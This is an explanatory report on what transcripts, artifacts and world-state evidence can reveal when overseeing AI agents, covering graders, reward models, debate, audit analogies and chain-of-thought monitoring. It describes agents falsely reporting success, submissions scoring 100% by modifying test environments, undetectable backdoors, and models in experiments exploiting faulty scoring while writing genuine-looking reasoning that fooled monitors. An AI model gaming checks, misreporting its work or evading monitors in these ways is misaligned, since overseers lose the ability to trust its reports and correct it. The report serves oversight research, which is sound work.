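# Oversight evidence from transcripts, artifacts and the world: what each source can and cannot reveal

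## What an oversight signal is

An oversight signal is a verdict, score or reward that a judge gives an AI system's behaviour, based on some evidence. The judge may be a person, another AI model or an ordinary computer program. The evidence is whatever the judge has access to, such as a chat log, a piece of code or a row in a database. The signal may be a pass or fail, a number, a preference for one answer over another, or an alert for someone to look more closely.

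Developers depend on such signals because they cannot tell from a modern system's code how it will behave. A large language model is a network of billions of numbers set by training, and an agent is such a model with tools that let it act over many steps, for instance by running programs or changing records. Nobody writes down in advance what these systems will do, so people find out by watching them and judging what they see.

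Developers use the verdicts in training, evaluation and monitoring. In training, the verdict serves as a reward, and software adjusts the model to make behaviour with high rewards more likely. Mistakes in the signal then become mistakes in the system. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, explains that a test reinforces the wrong behaviour when it passes a wrong solution and penalises the right behaviour when it fails a right one. In evaluation, a developer gives the system a batch of tasks and uses the verdicts to measure what it can do, often before deciding whether to release it.

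Monitoring covers the system in actual use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), for example, describes an AI model that reviews the sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents after they end, including their tool use and reasoning, and passes suspicious cases to people. Monitoring practice is less settled than testing practice. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, held three workshops on monitoring after deployment and reported repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

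These purposes can be more specific. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a paper on answering scientific questions with language models, also lists catching errors during a run and deciding whether to trust a particular answer. It separates the purpose of supervision from the choice of supervisor, so the same person or program could serve any of these purposes.

### The flight that was never booked

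Suppose someone asks an agent to book a flight. The agent looks up departures, picks one, and writes that the flight is booked, but the database holds no reservation.

The illustration comes from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's January 2026 guide for engineers, which uses it to distinguish two terms. The *transcript* is the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the agent's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. The sentence announcing the booking is part of the transcript, and the reservation, if one exists, is part of the outcome. The guide calls the judge a *grader*, meaning logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance. A task can have several graders, each of which examines some part of the transcript or the outcome.

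A grader that reads only the agent's last message will pass this run, while one that queries the database will fail it, even though both may be working as designed. Similarly, in WebArena, a set of test tasks for agents that use a web browser, the check on a purchase confirms that the order went through, because a confirmation page alone would not establish that.

Whether a reader can detect the missing reservation from the transcript also depends on why it is missing. If the agent never called the booking tool, a careful reader of the whole transcript could notice the missing call. If the tool returned a confirmation and the airline's system then dropped the booking, even a careful reader couldn't detect the failure, because the transcript would look the same as it does after a success.

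Even when we can check the database, someone still has to decide which final state counts as success. Anthropic reports that on a flight-booking problem in a test called τ²-bench, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and came up with a better solution for the user than the test's designers had foreseen, but failed the test as written.

### Five ways of producing a signal

Reward models began as a way to save human time. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which they preferred. They trained a second model to predict those choices and then trained the agent on that model's scores, so that people had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. With language models, people usually compare two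 answers to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard assumption, that only the difference between the two scores matters:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. If answer A scores one point higher, its chance is about 73%. A score therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers.

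*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a form of debate in which two AI systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. If one system recommends a holiday in Bali, the other can point out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which the judge might not have considered.

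A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code and checks whether it behaves correctly. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) defines two ways to turn test results into a training reward. The code can earn credit only if it passes every test, or in proportion to the share it passes. The Qwen Team builds such rewards from real software projects by undoing a past fix and asking an agent to repair the project. Before using the tests, the team confirms that the project fails them without the original fix and passes them with it.

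Process supervision means judging the steps of a piece of work, either alongside its result or instead of it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step of a model's mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a reward model on 800,000 of these labels. Human labels are expensive, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes many later attempts to generate step labels automatically, for example with software that checks formal logic.

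Outcome monitoring looks at the state of the world after the system has acted, or at later consequences. In tests of agents, according to *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a task usually counts as solved if the final state matches a target state, whatever route the agent took. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, a program compares a short digital fingerprint of the final database with one of the expected database. After release there is usually no target state, so developers use evidence such as user complaints, live error rates and experiments that give different users different versions.

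Two of these names are easy to misread. Lightman and colleagues contrast process supervision with "outcome supervision", which means checking a solution's final answer. The model wrote that answer, whereas the outcome in the flight example is a fact about a database. Monitoring a system in use is also not necessarily outcome monitoring, since the OpenAI arrangement that Tarre describes works from records of what the agents did.

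### The evidence and the judge

The common names for these methods also mix up the type of evidence with the type of judge. A "reward model" is a judge, but the term doesn't specify what evidence it evaluates. "Process supervision" means that the steps are assessed, whether by a person or a model. Debate is mostly a procedure for eliciting arguments for a judge to assess.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artifact Creation*, an August 2026 survey of AI systems that build things such as posters, software and videos, pull the two apart. In their account an evaluation signal pairs an "evidence channel", which specifies what someone observes, with an "evaluator", which turns the observation into a judgement. They list six channels:

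- reference inputs, such as specifications and source documents
- structured state, such as the hierarchy of parts inside a document
- rendered output, such as the finished page or video
- runtime behaviour, meaning what happens when the thing runs
- construction history, the record of how the system built it
- use outcomes, such as whether people could complete their task with it

The evaluators are fixed rules, models built for one narrow task, language models that interpret written criteria, and human reviewers. The channel does not determine the evaluator. For example, a layout rule and a human reviewer can both assess the same finished page, but their signals will differ in scope and go wrong in different ways.

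People choose judges largely on cost and consistency. Anthropic describes programs as fast, cheap and repeatable, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Language models work better for open-ended tasks, but their judgments vary from run to run and need to be calibrated against those of human experts. Human experts are slow and expensive.

The choice of judge can matter a great deal. Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. The test had several faults, including a grader that marked "96.12" as wrong because the listed answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive software setup, the score rose to 95%. Because both the setup and the grading changed, the figures do not isolate the effect of a better judge. But the rejected answer shows that a grader can have the evidence it needs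 and still score it incorrectly.

A better judge does not add evidence, though. If an experienced travel agent replaced the program that reads the agent's last message, the travel agent still would not have seen the database. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, since two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals it. *EIO-Agents* (2026), a proposal for evaluating agents, has a similar restriction. Tool results and records of the system's state can count as evidence of what an agent did, but a citation that an AI juror proposes can never count if it matches nothing in any source, because it reflects only what the juror believes.

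*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) contrasts a passive judge, which decides from the material it receives, with one that can plan checks and gather missing evidence itself. The second kind could query the airline's database and discover that the reservation is missing. This discovery depends on access to the database, without which even a brilliant judge would miss the problem. A one-line program with the same access would find it. Tools also do not guarantee a better verdict, as the survey's comparison of published scores found uneven gains.

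### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence about an AI system's work can come from the record of what the system said and did (the transcript), what it made (the artifact), or the state of affairs the user wanted it to change (the world). This three-way division combines distinctions that different authors drew for different purposes, and no single paper appears to have introduced it. Anthropic separates transcript from outcome. Wang and colleagues separate the delivered artifact from the path that led to it, and treat the consequences of its use as a further channel. Their six channels are narrower than the three sources, and several concern only the artifact.

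*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides the evidence differently. It examines five "sources of oversight signal", including a model's written reasoning, the activity inside its network and the design of its memory. Its aim is to identify which properties of AI models make oversight possible today and how those properties might erode. The list suits that purpose, but it does not separate an agent's account of a booking from the booking itself.

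Sorting evidence by where it comes from lets us ask which failures each source would leave invisible even to a judge who missed nothing in the evidence. The answer determines which fixes can work. A more careful judge may catch something that was overlooked in a transcript, but if the transcript never contained it, improving the judge won't help and the overseer has to look elsewhere.

The transcript is sometimes a better source than the world or the artifact. The Qwen Team notes that the tests in its coding tasks evaluate only the final state of the project. An agent may have worked out the repair itself or copied the original fix from the internet, and the finished code can be identical in both cases. The overseer needs the transcript to tell which happened.

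## Transcript, artifact and world: definitions and hard cases

The *transcript* is the record of a run: the system's messages, stated reasoning and tool calls, and the results returned to it. The *artifact* is the product of the work, such as code, a proof or a report, examined or run separately from the system's account of it. The *world* is the state of affairs that the user wanted to change, and its later consequences, observed independently of the system. Activity inside the model's network is a separate source of evidence.

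The definitions are easy to apply to the flight that nobody booked, but harder to apply to a screenshot or a satisfied customer. An evaluator can classify most hard cases by asking whether the system could have produced the same evidence for a claim if the claim were false. If so, the evidence is transcript for that claim, even if it arrives in a file called "outcome". An agent can write "the flight is booked" whether or not a reservation exists, but it can't put a reservation into the airline's database by describing one. An evaluator who reads the database therefore has a different kind of evidence.

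This is a test of *provenance*, meaning where a piece of evidence came from and who could have written or altered it before it reached the judge. "Could" refers to access, not motive, since an honest agent that misreads a web page writes the same false sentence as a dishonest one. An agent has "produced" evidence if it wrote it, picked which page to show, left an entry out, or was the only source of information for the person who then vouched for the result.

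A single file can be a different kind of evidence for different claims. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant asked to track February's spending and update a savings report. The saved report listed Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data the assistant had retrieved during the run showed $1,832.48. The report is an artifact when the question is whether it includes a total for Amazon, which can be checked by reading it, but it is only the assistant's word on how much the user spent. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) takes a similar view of records in general. It replaces the question of whether evidence is verifiable with the narrower one of which property the evidence supports, by what mechanism, under which trust assumptions and against which threat.

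### Tool results inside a transcript

Some transcript evidence can pass the provenance test, because part of a transcript comes from somewhere other than the agent. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) separates what the agent supplies, such as its reflections and the inputs it gives to tools, from what the environment returns, such as tool outputs. Those outputs pass the test only if the agent cannot rewrite the transcript, as when other software keeps the record. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which the log store and the key that signs the logs sit outside the tools the agent can call.

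A well-kept transcript is therefore strong evidence of what the agent did and what came back, but the evaluation rules in *EIO-Agents* count only some parts of it as evidence of the agent's behaviour. A tool result counts only if the evaluator also cites the call that produced it. User messages and retrieved documents never count. For instance, an instruction planted in a web page shows that an attack took place, but the judge needs something the agent did to show that the attack worked. Of 110 combinations of evidence type and source, the rules accept 11 outright and three more when the evaluator cites the matching call.

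Tool results can sometimes substitute for inspecting the world directly. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) reconstructs a customer's shopping cart by reapplying the successful tool results in order, and uses a judge only for questions of meaning or quality that the record can't settle. In a simulated shop where only the tools can change a cart, the reconstruction should match the actual cart. In a real shop, another member of the household might empty the cart, which the reconstruction would not show. The reconstructed cart is transcript evidence, and how well it substitutes for the real one depends on how far changes to the cart are limited to the tools.

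### The same content by two routes

Evidence can look satisfactory even when it came from the wrong source or is out of date. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) describes an experiment with AI agents that configure computer networks, each limited to one router. Before an operation can count as complete, trusted software collects observations from the routers and checks where each one came from and whether the network has changed since. The researchers prepared 27 sets of observations that looked satisfactory but had something wrong in their history. Some came from the wrong router, some included a substituted record, and some predated a fault. A judge that considered only the content accepted all 27 sets, while the checks on source and freshness rejected them all.

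The network was working in 18 of those cases, so the content-only judge reached a true conclusion on evidence that did not support it. In the nine cases with outdated observations, the network had failed and the judge was wrong, but nothing in the content distinguished these cases from the other 18.

The same reasoning applies to test results. If a coding agent writes that every test passed, that statement is transcript evidence. If the evaluator's software runs its own copy of the tests on the final code and logs the result, the log is artifact evidence. The case is harder when the agent runs the tests with one of its tools and the transcript includes the genuine output. The agent did not write that output, but it chose the command, and it may have edited the tests beforehand or the code afterwards. The output shows only that a command printed "passed" at one moment, so it counts as transcript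 evidence.

An official log can fail the test too. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating checks for agent tasks, recounts a finding that a submission could score 100% on three widely used benchmarks for coding and computer work without solving any of the tasks. The official tests ran inside an environment that the submission could modify, so a "passed" result could not show whether the original tests had run. Such a log belongs with the agent's own statements, even though the evaluator's software produced it.

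How to classify a **screenshot** depends on how it was obtained, just as it does for a sentence, although screenshots tend to look more objective. A screenshot is transcript if the agent supplies the image file, because the agent could have supplied a different one. It is also transcript if other software captures the screen whenever the agent asks. The agent can't invent the pixels in that case, but it still decides which page to capture and when. If an evaluator opens the page in a separate session after the run and takes a screenshot, that screenshot is evidence of the world, or at least of what a visitor to the page would see.

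*EnvOS* (2026), a framework for auditing agents that operate computers, points out that a page with faulty display logic can show the new value even though the database transaction never occurred. To establish that the transaction occurred, the evaluator needs a record of it. If the agent's job was to build the page, the evaluator's screenshot is evidence of the artifact, which Wang and colleagues would call rendered output.

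### When the answer is the product

**An essay or a proof is an artifact** when the question is how good it is. It can look like transcript because a chatbot delivers it in the same stream of messages as "your flight is booked". But the flight message reports a booking that exists elsewhere, if it exists at all, whereas a proof contains the steps that make it valid or invalid, so its validity depends only on the text. An essay's structure and clarity are also in the text and don't depend on who wrote it.

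That verdict does not apply to everything in the text. If the essay quotes an interview, the quotation is a claim about the world, and the system could have written it without any interview taking place. A note under the proof saying that the author has checked every line is transcript. For some tasks, though, the text is the only evidence. *Veritas* includes two sets of comparisons, LLMBar and JudgeBench, which have no environment before or after the run. The judge receives the task and two responses and returns a preference.

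**An answer matched to a key** is harder to classify, because the key records what somebody found out about the world. But the check only compares the system's answer with the key and does not observe any change the system made, so it is artifact evidence. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a project that builds practice environments for tool-using agents, stores snapshots of the state for tasks where the tools change something, and evidence about the answer for tasks where the agent only has to find something out. By the definitions here, the snapshots are world evidence and the evidence about the answer is artifact evidence.

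The answer key may be wrong because someone wrote it carelessly or because the facts have since changed. Anthropic notes that the correct answers to research tasks change as the reference material does. The system also must not have access to the key, since an answer copied from it is identical to one the system worked out.

### Simulated databases, simulated customers and real users

**A database inside a simulation is world evidence** about success at the simulated task. In a simulated airline, for example, the task is to change the database, and the evaluator can inspect it without relying on the agent's account. *Veritas* follows the same logic in its checks for τ²-bench, the customer-service test that includes the flight-booking problem. If comparing the database before and after the run can show whether a requirement was met, the check uses that comparison. It uses the agent's messages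 only for what the database cannot show. How well success in the simulation predicts success with a real airline is a separate question.

The boundary between artifact and world is less sharp than that between either of them and the transcript. In tests where an agent operates a whole computer, for example, the evaluator may inspect files, application settings and databases together. One rough way to separate artifact from world is to ask whether a copy would serve the same purpose as the original. A copied proof is still a proof and a copied program can run on another machine, but a flight reservation copied to another computer doesn't let anyone board the plane. By this criterion, a repaired software project is an artifact, while the number of customers who still encounter the bug after the repair is part of the world.

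Tests of customer-service agents often use **a simulated customer**, a second language model that plays a person with a problem. Although the agent doesn't write the customer's lines, a reply like "thanks, that's sorted" is usually not independent confirmation of a refund. If the simulated customer's only information about the refund comes from the agent, the agent could have prompted the same reply without issuing one, so the reply counts as transcript evidence. Anthropic's example of a refund task accordingly checks the system's records for the refund and uses written criteria to judge whether the agent was sympathetic and clear. The conversation is the right evidence for sympathy and clarity, though a language model may not react as an actual customer would.

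**A user's thumbs-up** is a verdict, so the user is better described as a judge than as a piece of evidence. The verdict's channel depends on what the user had seen before clicking. Someone who clicks as soon as the agent announces a booking is judging the transcript. Someone who clicks after reading a poem the chatbot wrote is judging an artifact. A traveller who gives a rating after the trip is judging what happened in the world. Most rating buttons appear right under the reply, so most thumbs-up signals about completed actions are verdicts on transcripts. However, if a developer only wants to know whether users are pleased, the click is a consequence in the world, provided the system can't press the button itself.

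### The objection that everything is transcript

One could argue that the distinction fails because all evidence reaches the judge as text or data, which makes all of it transcript. A judge checking the reservation sees only the result of a database query, which is a string of characters just as the agent's message is. A person looking at a screen is in much the same position.

Transcript, artifact and world are routes by which evidence arrives, not types of content, and text that arrives by different routes supports different conclusions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) works through a constructed teaching case in which a firm's AI agent sends documents by email. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment in advance. Three logs bear on whether the agent complied. The agent keeps one, the mail gateway that every external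 email passes through keeps another, and a server that stores approvals keeps the third. All three look to a reader like short lines of structured text.

For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation under an employee's name and the gateway's log records the delivery, but the approval server has no record of an approval. Zhao and colleagues don't have to weigh the confirmation against the missing approval, as a judge who treated all text alike would, because the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation and the agent can't write to the approval server. As long as the server's log is complete for the period, the email broke the policy.

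A digital signature authenticates the entries in a log but does not show whether any are missing. Elsewhere in the same case, the agent's log is signed and the signature checks out, but the log lists three emails with attachments where the gateway lists four. The gateway's record is limited too, since a person might have sent the fourth email from the same account. Zhao and colleagues also report an experiment in which other researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's supporting software kept about itself. A hash chain, which links entries so that later edits become visible, flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

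A better version of the objection is that a judge can't see provenance any more than it can see the reservation, since a label such as "source: mail gateway" is only more text. This is true, and AI judges may not use such labels well. In a further experiment, Zhang, Huang and Qiu altered sets of network observations to give each a visible defect, such as an outdated snapshot or a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a device. Two AI models examined 24 altered sets, three times each, and accepted every one. A simple program rejected all 24, but the researchers had written it for exactly those defects.

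The people who build the path to the judge therefore have to secure the evidence's provenance, because a judge can't recover it by reading more closely. They know, for example, which passwords the agent holds and which software writes each log, but this knowledge rests on assumptions. Zhang, Huang and Qiu assume that nobody has compromised the routers or the software that collects the observations, and instruments can mislead for other reasons. If an assumption fails, the evidence changes class. If an agent gains permission to edit the gateway's log, for instance, the log becomes transcript, even though every line may look the same.

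### Two other ways to divide oversight

Writers on AI training more often divide oversight into process and outcome. That division concerns which part of the work a judge assesses, and it is independent of the division into transcript, artifact and world. Outcome supervision can use evidence from any of the three. An answer key or a unit test checks an artifact, a sales figure comes from the world, and a final message in which the agent declares success is part of the transcript. All of these can be called outcomes, but an agent can produce the final message without having achieved anything.

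Process doesn't map onto the transcript either. Sanayei and colleagues tested five automated judges on 2,586 criteria from 100 runs of a personal assistant. Of these, 411 concerned process, such as whether the assistant used the required sources or did things in the right order. All five judges ran on the same underlying model. The team scored each by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge misses failures or raises false alarms.

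| Judge | Could inspect the final state | Could inspect the record of the run | F1 on process | F1 on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron (the team's own) | Yes | Yes | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Gandalf | Yes | No | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Archipelago | Yes | No | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Yes | Yes | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Autorubric | No | No | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Gandalf and Archipelago did well on process without the record of the run, presumably because many actions leave traces in the final state or in the reply. Sauron's advantage was larger on process than on outcome, as one would expect if some actions leave no such traces. But the judges differ in design as well as access, so the comparison can't isolate the value of the record. Agent-as-a-Judge had access to all the evidence available to Sauron and scored far lower.

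Human and automated judges can also each use evidence from more than one channel. A program can count the turns in a conversation or query a database, and a person can read the conversation or call the airline.

The table below classifies the five methods from the previous section and some of their mixed forms. "Stage" means the part of the work the verdict is about.

| Method | Form | Channel | Judge | Stage |
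|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | The judge has only the debaters' statements | Transcript | Person or AI model | The answer, through arguments about it |
| Debate | The judge also checks a document or fact that a debater points to | Transcript, with artifact or world | Person or AI model | The answer, through arguments about it |
| Reward model | Scores a message about what the system did | Transcript | Trained model | Result |
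| Reward model | Scores an essay or a piece of code by reading it | Artifact | Trained model | Result |
| Unit test | The evaluator runs the tests on the final code, out of the agent's reach | Artifact | Program | Result |
| Unit test | The agent runs the tests or quotes their results | Transcript | Whoever reads the record | Steps or result |
| Process supervision | Assesses stated reasoning or tool calls | Transcript | Person, AI model or program | Steps |
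| Process supervision | Assesses each line of a proof that the user asked for | Artifact | Person, AI model or program | Steps |
| Process supervision | Compares actions with a log the agent can't write to | Transcript and world | Person or program | Steps |
| Outcome monitoring | Queries the database after the run | World | Program | Result |
| Outcome monitoring | Tracks sales, error rates or returned goods | World | Person or program | Later consequences |
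| Outcome monitoring | Collects ratings from users who have only read the reply | Transcript | User | Result |

Whether something counts as artifact or transcript can depend on what the user wanted. Lightman and colleagues had people label mathematical solutions step by step. Those steps are part of the artifact if the user wanted a worked solution, but they are transcript if the user wanted only the final number, because they are then the model's account of how it got there. Judges can assess the steps in either case, and the reasons for assessing them don't affect the classification.

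### The comparison with auditing

Financial auditors have a similar problem, because a company's managers prepare the accounts and the auditor has to decide how far to rely on what the managers supply. The UK regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, offers several generalisations about reliability in *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025), the British text of the international standard ISA 500. Evidence is more reliable when it comes from independent sources outside the company, and internal records are more reliable when the company has effective controls over how staff prepare them. Evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than what they infer or hear about, documents are more reliable than oral statements, and originals are more reliable than copies.

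Much of this applies to overseeing agents. Asking an agent whether it booked the flight resembles what auditors call inquiry, and under the standard, inquiry alone is ordinarily not enough to establish that the accounts contain no material misstatement. Querying the airline's database resembles writing to a company's bank. Rerunning a program's tests resembles reperformance, in which the auditor independently repeats a procedure that the company's staff carried out. Under the standard, watching a procedure provides evidence only about the moment of watching, a limit similar to that of the outdated network observations. The standard's generalisations also have exceptions. For example, an independent source may be unreliable because it does not know the subject.

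Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, adapt the ranking to AI agents by grading evidence according to who could have altered it undetected:

- Grade 0 is the agent's own narrative.
- Grade 1 is a record that the agent can't alter but the company providing the agent could.
- Grade 2 is a record with an outside witness, so that later tampering would come to light.
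- Grade 3 is a record made inside protected hardware or by similar means, which guard against fabrication from the start.

The provenance test separates grade 0 from the other grades. It addresses distrust of the system under judgement, so an evaluator who also distrusts the developer needs the higher grades.

The comparison with auditing fails in several ways. Auditors prefer minutes taken at a meeting to a later recollection of it because people's memories change. A language model can write minutes as easily as it can make any other statement, so minutes add very little as evidence unless something else wrote them. Auditors can also ask for records that a company's banks and suppliers keep for their own reasons. An agent's log has no such counterpart by default, as Zhao and colleagues observe, so there is no second record to consult until someone builds the gateway.

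Accounts always describe something else, such as cash or stock in a warehouse, so audit evidence concerns things outside the document. A proof or a program, however, can itself be what is being checked. Running a program is enough to show that it crashes on start-up, without confirmation from a third party.

Which of the three channels is best also depends on the question, so the world does not always rank above the transcript. Under the standard, auditors judge evidence by its relevance as well as its reliability. An auditor who examines the debts recorded in a company's books can find debts that the company overstated. To find debts that it left out, the auditor has to look elsewhere, for example at unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements. Similarly, an airline's database is the better source on whether a flight is booked, but it cannot show whether the agent read the traveller's medical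 files during the task.

The IAASB (2026), the board that writes the international version of the standard, is revising it. In August it proposed a new definition of audit evidence to reflect "today's digital environment", and it is taking comments until 15 December. The proposal states general principles instead of rules for particular technologies.

Whichever definition is used, a reliable record may still cover less than its reader assumes. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a monitoring service that recorded digital fingerprints of pages at 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page, and 74 of those had returned exactly the maximum amount of data the service could read. A fingerprint of a page cut short can be authentic at grade 3, but it is evidence only about the part before the cut.

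## When no judge could detect a failure from the evidence given

Evidence can be authentic and complete and still look the same whether the system succeeded or failed. A little notation makes this exact. Let w stand for everything that happened in a run, including the state of the world afterwards. A channel C turns w into the evidence C(w), and a judge J turns that evidence into a verdict, J(C(w)). Now take a successful run s and a failed run f that leave identical evidence:

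C(s) = C(f), so J(C(s)) = J(C(f)) for every judge J

A failed run f is a *blind spot* of the channel if it leaves exactly the same evidence as a successful run s. A judge that sees only this evidence can reject f only by also rejecting s. Deciding at random doesn't help, because both runs then have the same chance of passing.

Each of the three sources can lack evidence of a failure. The transcript doesn't show that the airline dropped a booking after confirming it, and the airline's database doesn't show whether the agent read the traveller's medical files. A program that fails only on inputs nobody tried gives the same test results as a correct one.

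Whether a failure is a blind spot also depends on what counts as failure. If the failure is that the agent never called the booking tool, the transcript shows it. A claim that the transcript is blind is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the question the judge is trying to answer.

### A hundred bookings

Suppose an agent attempts 100 flight bookings and 80 succeed. In ten of the failures, the agent reports in its final message that there is no booking. In the other ten, it reports a booking in the same words it uses after a success.

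If an agent attempts 100 flight bookings, it might report 90 successes, of which 80 are real, and admit ten failures. A judge who reads only the agent's final messages does best by passing all 90 reported successes and rejecting the ten admitted failures. This policy gives 90 correct verdicts but catches none of the ten false successes. A judge who queries the airline's database catches all ten.

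| Evidence | Correct verdicts out of 100 | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| None (the judge passes every run) | 80 | 0 of 20 |
| Final message, when the agent admits 10 failures | 90 | 10 of 20 |
| Final message, when the agent claims success every time | 80 | 0 of 20 |
| Database | 100 | 20 of 20 |

Being stricter makes the message reader less accurate. If it rejects half of the 90 announcements at random, it will on average catch five false successes and reject 40 good bookings, so its correct verdicts fall from 90 to 55.

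If the agent claims success after all 20 failures, the judge cannot tell from its message whether a flight was booked, and does no better than someone who passes every run without reading it. The judge's reported success rate rises from 90% to 100%, even though the agent still books only 80 flights.

### Absent, out of reach or overlooked

A judge can miss a failure for three reasons, which call for different remedies. The evidence may lack the information needed to detect the failure, which is a blind spot. The information may be present but infeasible to extract. Or a competent judge could have found it, in which case missing it is a *judge error*.

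If a careless judge overlooks three of the ten admissions in the final messages, the score drops to 87. AI judges do make errors like these, and a more careful judge could correct all three. The other ten of the 13 wrong verdicts would remain, because no judge could detect those failures from the final messages alone.

Evidence can contain information that an overseer has no feasible way to extract, and the clearest examples come from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor, a hidden way to change the model's outputs, that no efficient procedure can detect even from a complete description of the model. For an overseer with ordinary computing resources, this is as bad as missing evidence, although a secret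 key or enough computing time would reveal the backdoor and could not recover information the evidence never contained. Reconstructing the rule that triggers a backdoor is a separate problem from detecting one. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if the rule enters training only through the labels of the examples, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct it.

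It is easier to show that evidence is sufficient to detect failures than to show that it isn't. Showing that it is sufficient takes only one judge who reliably separates successes from failures using that evidence. Even if a hundred judges can't do this, that proves very little, because the next one might. To show that no judge could detect a failure, someone has to know how the evidence is produced and identify a success that would have left the same evidence.

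### How much a signal can help

The booking example has only two possible messages, so counting is enough. For longer evidence, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on how much any judge could gain. The paper considers a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A monitor sees the prompt and the reasoning, but not the answer, and predicts whether the answer has some property, such as being code that works only on the tests the model could see.

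They compare the best possible monitor of the reasoning with the best possible monitor that has only the prompt. Write X for the prompt, Z for the reasoning and Y for the property. The gain in accuracy then satisfies

0 ≤ gain ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

The quantity I(Y; Z | X) is the *mutual information* between the property and the reasoning given the prompt. It measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the property for someone who already has the prompt. If it is zero, the gain is zero for every monitor.

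The same inequality applies to other signals, including the final messages in the booking example. When the agent admits ten of its failures, the mutual information between message and booking is about 0.19 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The formula then allows a gain of up to 61 percentage points over passing everything, but the actual gain is 10 points. When the agent always claims success, the mutual information and the gain are both zero. The bound is strict only when there is almost no information, so it is more useful for ruling out a source of evidence than for recommending one.

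Evidence can also be informative about the wrong thing. A model's reasoning may reveal much about the code it will write, such as which functions it will use, but not whether the code works in general. Anwar and colleagues prove that the reasoning must be informative about the output for a monitor to gain anything from it, but that this isn't sufficient.

Actual monitors are less accurate than the best possible monitor, and the paper splits the error responsible into two parts. The *information gap* measures how badly the monitor predicts a model's output from that model's reasoning. The *elicitation error* measures how badly the monitor would judge the property even if it had the output. The monitor's accuracy can be lower than the best possible monitor's by at most the square root of twice the sum of these two errors.

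Like the other term, the "information gap" compares an actual monitor with the best possible monitor of the same evidence. Information missing from the evidence also limits the best possible monitor, so the gap doesn't measure missing information, despite its name. Anwar and colleagues show that the gap disappears if the monitored model serves as its own monitor, since it predicts its own outputs correctly from its own reasoning. Changing the judge could never remove a blind spot. In this report, both terms count as judge error or, in extreme cases, as information that the monitor can't feasibly extract.

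### What the monitoring experiments found

The team then trained small language models on tasks with faulty scoring and measured how well a monitor could tell genuine solutions from ones that only exploited the fault:

- In a coding task, the model had two visible tests to pass, and the researchers kept a third back to check whether the code was a general solution.
- In a mathematics task, the scoring software accepted the right answer or any negative number.
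- In a third task the model translated mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, and the software checked only that the result compiled, so an empty statement could pass.

In the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when the reward depended only on the task score. The model wrote working that looked genuine, including correct intermediate steps, and then exploited the fault in its answer, which the monitor could not see. When the researchers also rewarded the model for gaining the monitor's approval, the monitor's accuracy fell further in all three tasks.

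A separate AI judge rated the legibility of the final models' reasoning above 3.9 on a scale from 0 to 4 in every condition, so hard-to-read text wasn't the problem. Its ratings of how completely the reasoning explained the answer varied much more. On the coding task, these ratings rose from 0.8 under the task reward alone to 2.6 when the researchers rewarded both the monitor's approval and mutual information between reasoning and output. The researchers estimated mutual information by checking whether an output was more probable given its own reasoning than given the reasoning from other attempts at the same prompt.

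The extra reward kept the monitor's accuracy high on the coding and mathematics tasks. On the Lean task, where mutual information was already weakly linked to monitor accuracy, the reward reduced the exploitation of faulty scoring but did not end it.

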